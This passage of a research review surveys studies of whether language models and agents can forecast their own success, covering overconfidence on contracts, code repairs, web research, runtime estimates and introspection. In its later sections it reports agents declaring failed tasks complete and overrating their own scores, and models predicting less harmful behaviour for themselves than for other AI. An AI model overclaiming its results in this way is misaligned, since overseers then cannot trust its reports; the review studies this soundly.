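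GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts a little but accepted far fewer offers, about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

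Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at ranking the tasks. The arithmetic shows how this is possible:

average profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every task earns ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per offer. Its forecasts may have distinguished solvable from unsolvable tasks equally well from the start, but they didn't affect its earnings while it accepted everything.

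In clinical terms, this is more like a gain in intellectual awareness than in anticipatory awareness, because Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious about contracts in general but no better at identifying the ones it would fail. The instructions may partly explain this, since they told every model to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 had the same instructions and a record of its own failures, but its forecasts stayed high. Similarly, the paralysed patients whom Kirsch and colleagues tested reported a failure and immediately predicted that they would do better.

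### Sensible choices from inflated forecasts

A model can accept bad contracts because its forecasts are wrong or because its decisions don't follow them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model accepted offers when its forecast was above a threshold and declined the rest. Nearly all decisions fitted this rule, with a threshold that could shift with the profit so far.

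At the threshold *p*, a model with a profit of *w* dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the utility, or subjective value, of that profit. For someone who cares only about average profit, the threshold is 50%. Suppose instead that a model with no profit yet accepts only when its forecast is above 80%. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, the equation gives u(−1) = −4, which means that losing a dollar weighs four times as much as gaining one.

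All the models were risk-averse in this sense. This helps explain why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts led it to decline so many offers, since many of its forecasts were probably just above a high threshold.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose rationally given their forecasts, and did badly because the forecasts were too high. The evidence that they chose rationally is weaker than the equation makes it seem. Any threshold between 0 and 100% produces a utility that rises with profit, so the equation cannot be used to identify an irrational model. Only the consistency of the threshold tests rationality. The models also wrote the forecast and then the decision on a single line, which made it easy to match the decision to the forecast. A harder test would take the forecast and the decision from separate conversations.

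### An estimate after every tool call

In the third experiment, agents tried to repair 499 real faults in open-source software, with up to 70 tool calls for each. They estimated their chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and once more after submitting the repair. The ten versions tested ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four of them used extended reasoning.

All ten agents were overconfident. Barkan and colleagues expected the agents' estimates to improve as they learned more about each task, but every Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures after submission than after the first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than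 the others.

The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose and then fell below its starting point. For example, a model might give two repairs a 70% chance of success after the first call, when one will succeed and the other will fail. By the tenth call, its estimate is 95% for the good repair and 75% for the bad one, so it ranks them correctly. By the fortieth, its estimate for the bad repair has also risen to 95%, and it no longer distinguishes the two. The early estimates could have flagged failing repairs, but the difference disappeared because the model kept gaining confidence in them.

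Several Sonnet models were then significantly better again at ranking their repairs when the researchers asked them to reflect on what they had submitted. Like the patient who had heated the oil too soon, they could find signs of trouble when told to check.

### A second copy of the model as judge

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt each task and a separate copy estimate that attempt's chance of success. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks from a collection in which solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

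Before the work began, the copy could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything. At 25, 50 and 75% of the way through, it saw the record of the work so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change and the altered code, but not the steps the worker had taken. In a variant of this last condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

The table shows the average predicted success, with the AUROC in brackets.

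| When the copy judged | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
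| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After the work, the copies predicted 2 to 3.5 times as many successes as there were. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could barely rank one task above another.

The estimates fell during the work in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. This alone doesn't show emergent awareness, because confidence fell in successful attempts as well as failed ones, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). Three quarters of the way through, Claude's copy was no longer overconfident on average, predicting a success rate of 17% when the true rate was 27%. But its estimates separated successes from failures hardly better than chance.

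Unfinished work may simply look bad to a reader who does not know what comes next. Claude's average estimate went back up from 17% to 61% when its copy saw a finished change without the struggle that had produced it.

Telling the copies to look for bugs lowered all three averages. In one task, a program that retrieved book records was leaving out an identifier, and a one-line addition meant to fix this failed. The copy without the instruction found the addition plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The copy looking for bugs found that a later part of the program would still drop the identifier, and gave it a 25% chance.

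Lower estimates do not necessarily separate successes from failures better. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failures, so it barely helped the copy tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction of GPT's ordinary estimates gave much better calibration than the search for bugs. For Gemini, the estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and for Claude by 8 and 16. Estimates should fall more on failures, as they did here, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The search for bugs also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per attempt against 23.

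The copies seemed to rank tasks better before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. On a task involving a browser's dark mode, the copy asked beforehand estimated a 45% chance of success because the worker might not know the exact name of a setting. The copy asked afterward saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the judge from the task's difficulty.

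The evidence for this advantage is weak. GPT's AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it, but the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.46 to 0.70. Claude's intervals are about as wide, and Gemini's difference was only 0.02. The researchers find it suggestive that all three models scored higher before the work, but this would happen one time in eight if there were no real difference and the three results were independent. The results were not fully independent, because the models attempted the same 100 tasks.

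### Searching the web for an answer

Six months later, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found that agents could judge their work well once they had finished it. They tested five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on 646 questions. Most required persistent web searching, and the rest were expert-level questions from many fields. The working agent stated its own confidence with each tool call.

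Halfway through the task, neither stated confidence nor any of the statistical measures the researchers took from the models' output had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way none reached 0.70. At the last step, stated confidence ranked the attempts well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but it was still much too high, averaging 65% when only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak estimates halfway through a task to changes in search direction. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched twice for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% and then 65% confidence, and next for headmasters whose pupil won the Nobel Prize, reporting 60%. It reported only 55% for a search that combined the clues, but that search led it to Francis L.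 Bartels. It ended at 95%, having abandoned the searches that the earlier figures applied to.

On the main set of web questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the final answer was right. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation rose among easy, medium and hard questions alike, so difficulty alone does not explain the increase.

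The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Steps after the last change of direction are also closer to the end, when the agent has more information anyway. On the expert-level questions, only 37% of attempts contained a detected change, yet early confidence was a poor guide there as well. The detector missed about a quarter of the changes in a sample the researchers checked by hand, though.

The wording of the question also matters, and none of the three wordings used asked whether the agent would succeed at the task by any route. In the main experiment, the agent had to say how likely its next step was to turn up useful information. Li and colleagues tried two other wordings with one model and saw the same rise towards the end, but both asked whether the current path would lead to the right answer. An agent that is about to abandon its path should give a low number even if it expects to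 succeed another way.

For these research tasks, the final estimate was more useful than the ones made midway. Agents gave more correct answers for a similar amount of work when they were restarted after finishing with confidence below 90%, and were told that their last answer was probably wrong, than when they had to stop and reflect whenever their confidence dropped midway. These agents had no special training in forecasting, unlike those in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which learn to estimate the outcome at every step.

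### Why the results differ

Halfway through a task, the results are similar because most of the estimates were poor. They conflict at the end of the task, where the research agents reached 0.85 and the copies that judged finished code reached at most 0.58, or 0.64 when they looked for bugs.

| | December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | The working agent | A second copy of the model | The working agent |
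| What it saw halfway | Its own work so far | The record of the work so far | Its own work so far |
| What it saw at the end | Its own work and the repair | The finished code only | Its own work and the answer |
| Question halfway | Will the repair succeed? | Will the attempt succeed? | Will this step be useful? |
| Task | Software repairs | Larger software changes | Web research and expert questions |
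| Ranking at the end | Better than at the start for 4 of 10 | AUROC 0.51 to 0.58 | AUROC 0.85 on average |

The kind of task probably explains part of the gap. A research question like the one about the headmaster lists the conditions a correct answer must meet, so an agent can check its answer against them. A change to a program can look right and still fail a test the agent has never seen.

But estimates on software tasks are not always poor. Li and colleagues also gave three of their models 89 command-line tasks, and the working agents' AUROCs were between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. They were also better halfway, at 0.66 to 0.78. The researchers point out that commands change files, which makes it harder to start again in a new direction, and the agents did change direction less often than on the web.

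A better explanation is that an agent that has done the work can take account of failed commands and fruitless searches, whereas the copies that judged finished code saw only the code. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, where a failed attempt shows no obvious sign of failure. Stated confidence after these tasks had an average AUROC of 0.72, while an estimate based on records of earlier attempts reached 0.86.

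It may matter much less whether the judge is the worker or a copy. A copy of a model that receives the full record of the work is in almost the same position as the worker, whereas a patient's sister who watches her cook still has a different brain and different memories. Li and colleagues tried something close to this in one of their alternative wordings, where a separate call to the model reviewed the record after each step. Its estimates also became much more accurate towards the end.

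Partway through a task, an outside judge can predict the outcome better than the model doing it, just as relatives can notice a patient's lapses before the patient does. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's web searches and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7 did better, with 0.93 compared with 0.81. The copies in the February study also saw the record halfway through but did little better than chance, so a judge may need a specific sign to look for as well as the record.

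The 2025 results fit this explanation least well. Those agents could see their whole history, yet most still ranked their repairs no better at the end than at the start. This may be because they were older models. The mix of tasks could also matter, because a high AUROC is easier to reach when some tasks are trivial and others hopeless. The most direct test of the explanation would be to repeat the February study and show the final judges the record of the work as well as the code.

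### Forecasting how long the work will take

None of these three studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested some of them in October, but asked for a different forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 estimated how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, including science questions, programming and office work. They then did the tasks in separate sessions, with no time limit.

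| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical error, in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

With a typical error of 2.6 times, a ten-minute job might get a forecast of 26 minutes or just under four. The agents' forecasts did get longer for longer tasks, so the identical medians do not mean that they gave a stock answer. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol's and Fable's forecasts for it were typically about eight times as long, and Astra's about thirteen times as long.

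Earlier models had come much closer to giving the same forecast for every task. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from scratch, and both predicted that most of them would take roughly an hour and a half. Opus looked well calibrated because its attempts took 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5's attempts averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too long. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, so the improvement may not be due to the newer models.

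People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The agents in the main study overestimated, so general optimism about their own performance cannot explain their forecasts. In another preliminary study, Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long, so the agents were not just repeating human working times.

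An agent's runtime forecast can be too long because the agent stops early, even if it correctly estimated how long the task requires. For example, if an agent forecasts 15 minutes for a task that needs 15, then submits faulty work after six, its forecast looks pessimistic. A runtime forecast is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent expects to succeed.

The agents judged elapsed time well after a task, but only when they could see evidence of it. For 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates of how long it had taken were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the factor rose to 5.4. A patient can likewise work out her score after a test by counting the words she remembers saying.

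### Declaring the work finished

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to score their own work on the rebuilt programs. The true score was the percentage of hidden tests that the program passed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and the scores they gave themselves had little relation to their true scores on individual programs. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, and gave itself a score in the mid-90s on several programs where its true score was below 50.

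Claude Opus 5 mostly scored itself too low, typically by more than ten points. Its programs passed about 97% of the tests on average, which left almost no room to overestimate, so the low guesses don't necessarily show that it is less prone to overconfidence. On one very hard program, Opus 5 and Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

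An agent also makes an implicit postdiction whenever it decides it has finished. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents on professional engineering software, 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's ended with the agent declaring the task complete, compared with 40% for the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash. Weaker models more often ran out of turns before they could declare anything, so this difference does not show that stronger models are less aware of their mistakes. Still, the stronger models did not catch most of their failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) likewise found overclaiming in 78% of 800 attempts at research tasks by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

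More time might not help. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tested agents on long programming projects in November, reports that failing agents seldom used the time they had. They checked their work, but often against their own expectations. In one attempt, Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every test the model had been given but got the size of floats (elements that text flows around) wrong. Only two of the tests it could see covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

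Tests that an agent writes itself have the same weakness, because an agent that has misread the instructions will build the misreading into its tests. In a successful attempt at a project on encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided this by setting up an independent test suite and fixing the bugs it exposed. In a failed attempt at the same project, Gemini 4 Argon checked its work against only one existing program.

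## 2026: own ability, task difficulty or this attempt

Suppose an agent gives itself a 10% chance of fixing a bug in a program, and then fails. The bug may be too obscure for any current model to fix. It may be one that most models could fix, but this agent is weak in the programming language involved. Or the agent may usually fix such bugs, but has just deleted a file it needs. The forecast is equally accurate in all three cases. An agent could foresee that it would fail because a bug was too obscure without knowing anything about itself. To foresee the other failures, it would have to know about its weakness in the language or its mistake with the file.

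McGlynn and Kaszniak separated what patients believed about a task from what they believed about themselves by also asking them to predict a relative's score. Researchers can do something similar with models by checking whether a model's forecasts fit its own results better than they fit another model's.

A model can have a high AUROC even if its forecasts don't reflect how its performance differs from another model's. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions. Both get six easy ones right and two hard ones wrong, and each gets a different one of the remaining two right. Both forecast a 90% chance of success on the easy questions, 10% on the hard ones and 50% on the other two. Each has an AUROC of 0.98, but their forecasts are identical, so they don't capture the difference in performance. Only forecasts for the two questions on which their results differed could have captured it.

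### Does the more confident model do better?

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for this kind of knowledge in 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their six sets of questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. Before attempting each question, each model gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer correctly.

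The researchers first used factor analysis to find out how far the models agreed about which questions were hard. It works in three steps:

1. Treat each yes or no as the result of a hidden score. A model says yes when its score for a question is above its own threshold, so a bold model and a cautious one can rank the questions identically and still give different answers.
2. For each pair of models, estimate the correlation between their hidden scores. Suppose the bold model says yes to 80 of 100 questions and the cautious one says yes to 40 of those 80 and to no others. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. But whenever they disagree, it is the bold model that says yes, so a single shared ranking fits their answers perfectly and the hidden scores have a correlation of 1.
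3. Work out how many separate rankings it takes to account for the correlations among all the models. If one ranking accounts for most of them, the models largely agree about what is hard and differ mainly in how readily they say yes.

On general knowledge questions, a single ranking accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence, far more than any other. One ranking also stood out on the academic and legal questions, though less clearly. The models shared no single ranking in mathematics and programming, but Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory because the data did not fit the method's assumptions.

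The models largely failed on the same questions, so it was sensible for them to agree about which ones were hard. A single ranking of the questions accounted for about 68% of the variation in their general-knowledge results. But the ranking by confidence did not match the ranking by success very well. Their correlation was 0.59 across all the general-knowledge questions, and 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models gave the same forecast or had the same result. On the harder mathematics set, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Some of the drop is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation to predict.

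The pairwise test measures more directly whether models know their own strengths. It compares two models on the questions that only one of them expects to answer. If the models know what they are good at, whichever one is confident should succeed where the other fails more often than the reverse. Moran and Whiting summarised the result for each pair with Kendall's tau, which is positive, up to a maximum of 1, if the more confident model tends to do better, zero if confidence makes no difference, and negative if the more confident model tends to do worse.

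The average tau was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on the harder mathematics set and 0.072 on the easier one. These values are tiny, though too large to be due to chance, and they can arise without self-knowledge. Suppose model B refuses every question and always predicts that it cannot answer. Model A is more confident than B whenever it predicts success, and more accurate whenever it answers correctly. If A's predictions merely track which questions are hard for everyone, tau will be positive. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. The association disappeared on every set except the easier mathematics problems.

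This exception came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had training in step-by-step reasoning and the other did not. The median tau was 0.129 in those pairs and not significantly different from zero in pairs of the same kind. When Moran and Whiting read the replies, they found that reasoning models had often solved the problem while predicting whether they could, so their "forecasts" were really postdictions. This explains why reasoning models had an advantage over models that made no attempt. It does not fully explain why two reasoning models had no advantage over each other, because if both try a problem and only one gets stuck, their confidence should still differ.

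Matching the models on accuracy also excludes a model's knowledge of its general ability. A weak model that predicts failure more often than a strong one may know that it is weak in general, which is closer to intellectual awareness than to anticipatory awareness. The models showed little sign of this either, since their overall confidence was a poor guide to their overall accuracy.

A yes-or-no forecast may hide some knowledge, because a model will answer yes whether its confidence is 55% or 95%. Moran and Whiting partly addressed this by asking selected models the same question 20 times and using the share of yes answers as a finer forecast. In six of seven comparisons, the average forecast of all the models predicted the selected model's success better than its own forecast did. For GPT-4o on the easier mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.74 for the group and 0.63 for GPT-4o itself.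 An average of many forecasts is less noisy than one model's, so the group's could be more accurate even if each model had a little self-knowledge.

The models' reasoning also contained information about their performance that their forecasts did not reflect. A simple formula that took account of the question and counted words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in a model's reasoning about its forecast beat the repeated forecasts on three of the six sets. On the legal questions, the formula's AUROC was 0.79, while Gemini Flash's own forecasts did no better than chance.

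### Evidence for privileged knowledge

Other researchers have found that models have information about themselves that outsiders cannot work out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own replies. For example, a model was given the start of a sentence and had to predict the second character of its continuation without writing the continuation first. The researchers trained Llama 70B on thousands of such questions about itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time.

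GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time, so Llama's advantage in predicting itself was not due to greater general ability. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap between them in predicting Llama. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

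*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does merely because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. Llama may tend towards Llama-like replies, for instance, and so give them whichever model it has to predict. The experiment with changed behaviour is harder to explain this way, but it also fits an explanation that Binder and colleagues favour, in which the model works out its reply internally and then reports the second character of that reply. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since they cannot compose a whole story before producing the first word.

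If this is right, the model makes a silent attempt, as models may also do when they forecast their accuracy on short questions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such an attempt gives a model privileged access, because its report depends on something an outsider cannot get from the question alone. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as well as use them. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal activity to do so, but nobody takes this as a sign that it is examining that activity.

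*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models by their choices instead of asking how confident they were. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. It first sees the teammate's record on 50 other questions. A model that can predict its own performance should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest. Ackerman used an earlier test to establish which questions each model could answer.

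Many of the models were somewhat more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly in the earlier test, even after Ackerman allowed for signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. The effect was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member could have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models tended not to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record.

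In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong and has to choose another, but it cannot see what it chose before. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Models can also change their answers because the request is worded differently, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have.

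Ackerman checked whether models were choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. None of these explained the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, reports that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it chose its previous runner-up 73% of the time. Random choice among the other three options would give 33%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o had some access to what it would have answered, but not that it could tell whether the answer was right.

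### Which findings conflict

Binder and colleagues' results are compatible with Moran and Whiting's, because predicting an answer is different from predicting whether it is correct. A model might predict that it would say "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and still be confident of getting the question right. Binder and colleagues also trained their models for the task, and before training the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common reply. An earlier test by Kadavath's group is closer to Moran and Whiting's question. As Binder and colleagues note, the group checked whether models trained to produce P(IK) predicted their own knowledge better than another model's, and found mixed but generally positive results.

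A model's internal activity may contain knowledge that is missing from its statements. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the activity of either that model or another one as it processed the question. Across all the questions, the model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than the other model's did. But on about 80% of factual questions the two models were either both right or both wrong, so a probe could do well on one model by predicting whether the other would succeed.

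Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions that only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own activity had a small advantage for factual questions, usually between 0.015 and 0.035 in AUROC, but none for mathematics. This makes sense if models have memorised different facts but have difficulty with the same kinds of problem. The finding is consistent with Moran and Whiting's results because they tested models' outputs, which need not reflect everything that a probe can detect.

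Ackerman's findings conflict with theirs more directly, since both studies tested whether models without special training can predict which questions they can answer. The disagreement may be due to the controls. Ackerman controlled for how hard a question looked and, for some models, for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get it right, but not for how other models had done. If a question looks easy and people would find it easy, but language models tend to get it wrong, a model that passes it to a teammate may be using only the information that models are bad at such questions. Someone could settle this by reanalysing Ackerman's data with the other models' results as a control.

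A similar disagreement exists about behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when the predictions came from what the other models said about themselves. The one consistent difference was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

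*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations. Models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Both results could be true, because a model may be able to give a useful explanation of a particular answer and still be unable to forecast how often it will give in to pressure.

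Training may also produce knowledge that models otherwise lack. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. To prevent a model from scoring well just by always saying yes, they used a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of yes among questions it gets right) − z(share of yes among questions it gets wrong)

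Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that says yes equally often whether its answer is right or wrong scores zero. Gemini 3 Flash's yes or no matched its result on 91% of questions, but it said yes to 96% of them and got 93% right, so the match rate was bound to be high. Its d′ was 0.68, lower than GPT-5.2's 0.94 or Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95.

Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of each open model and repeatedly moved its weights towards the copies that answered best and judged their answers best. This raised the d′ of one small model from 0.29 to 1.02. But a model can also get a high d′ by saying yes to questions that are easy for everyone. The researchers therefore taught a model invented facts, then trained it with this method on ordinary trivia only. The model also became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts, and a general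 sense of which trivia is well known could not have helped it with those.

### Paying an agent to be honest

Moran and Whiting's test separates a model's own ability from the difficulty of the question. Each model made only one forecast, before it began, so the test does not cover knowledge of how a particular attempt is going. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Ashutosh Hathidara studied that knowledge in agents that estimate, at every step of a task, how likely they are to succeed in the end. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and worked on text-based household tasks, adventure games and online shopping.

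Hathidara trained them with the Brier reward, which compares each step's confidence with the final outcome:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here *c* is the stated probability of success, and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the true chance of success is 30%. If the agent says 30%, it gets 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when it succeeds and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when it fails. On average it gets 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. The table shows the average for other stated probabilities.

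| Stated chance of success | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward when the true chance is 30% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

In general, if the true chance is *p*, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's stated probability *c* affects only the last term, which is zero when *c* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. Accurate statements earn the highest average reward only because the error is squared. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between *c* and *Y*, an agent with a 30% chance of success would average 0.58 by saying 30% and 0.70 by saying 0%, so it would learn to overstate its certainty.

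Honest probabilities can still be uninformative. An agent that cannot tell one task from another gets the most reward by stating its average success rate every time.

Hathidara trained the agents on recordings of an untrained agent's attempts and tested them on other recordings. The table shows the AUROC of the confidence stated at each step, which measures how well it ranked steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones. The fourth column gives the AUROC of a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column gives the AUROC of the trained agent's confidence after Hathidara removed the part that step number and output length could explain.

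| Setting | Untrained | Trained | Step number and length alone | Trained, with these removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| Adventure games | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| Online shopping | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training helped in all three settings, but in two of them the formula did better than the trained agent. The formula can do well without any insight into the task because successful attempts tend to end sooner than failing ones, so an agent still working at step 40 is probably failing, whatever it has just done. The last column shows that training also taught the agents something beyond this pattern, since the same correction left the untrained agent's confidence close to chance.

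### Which tasks or which attempts

Hathidara trained agents on live household tasks, with several attempts at each task, to find out what they had learned. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard one. It states 80% confidence throughout every easy attempt and 20% throughout every hard one. Its AUROC is 0.83 over all twelve attempts but 0.5 among attempts at the same task, because its confidence never varies within a task. The agent's confidence therefore reflects which task is harder, but not how a particular attempt is going.

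The trained agents showed much the same pattern. Over the first three steps, the AUROC across all tasks and attempts rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. It did not improve significantly when Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task. The largest change came at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. The AUROC there rose from a barely informative 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, because the trained agents had learned to recognise from the start which tasks they would probably fail.

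The agents' training probably contributed to this. When every attempt at a task fails, the reward lowers the agent's confidence at every step of every attempt, so the agent learns that the task is hopeless. To learn what a failing attempt looks like, it needs tasks with both successes and failures to compare. The test also included at most 20 such tasks for each version of the agent, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

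In the adventure games, the trained agent did become better at telling apart attempts at the same game. Its AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt. Since nothing had happened yet at the first step, the agent must have been judging the move it had just chosen. This is knowledge about the attempt, but it does not help an agent notice when something goes wrong later.

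Predicting which tasks will fail also doesn't require knowing one's own ability. Hathidara did not compare the forecasts with other models' results, so the agents may have learned which household tasks are hard for any small model. That distinction matters little to someone deciding which tasks to give an agent. After training, 56 to 66% of the early steps in the top tenth by confidence came from successful attempts, compared with 49% before training and about 20% of all early steps. But the training would be little help to someone who wants to stop an attempt when it goes wrong, just as the untrained research agents' confidence was of little use halfway through a search.

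The agents' calibration improved far more than their discrimination. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to at most 0.12. As Hathidara points out, much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agents' average confidence fell from 48% to between 8 and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

### Damaging a model and asking whether it knows

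Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, degraded models and asked them about it, to create a closer parallel to a patient's loss of ability. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers often quantize them, which means storing them less precisely to save memory. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16, so the less precise versions are approximations of the original.

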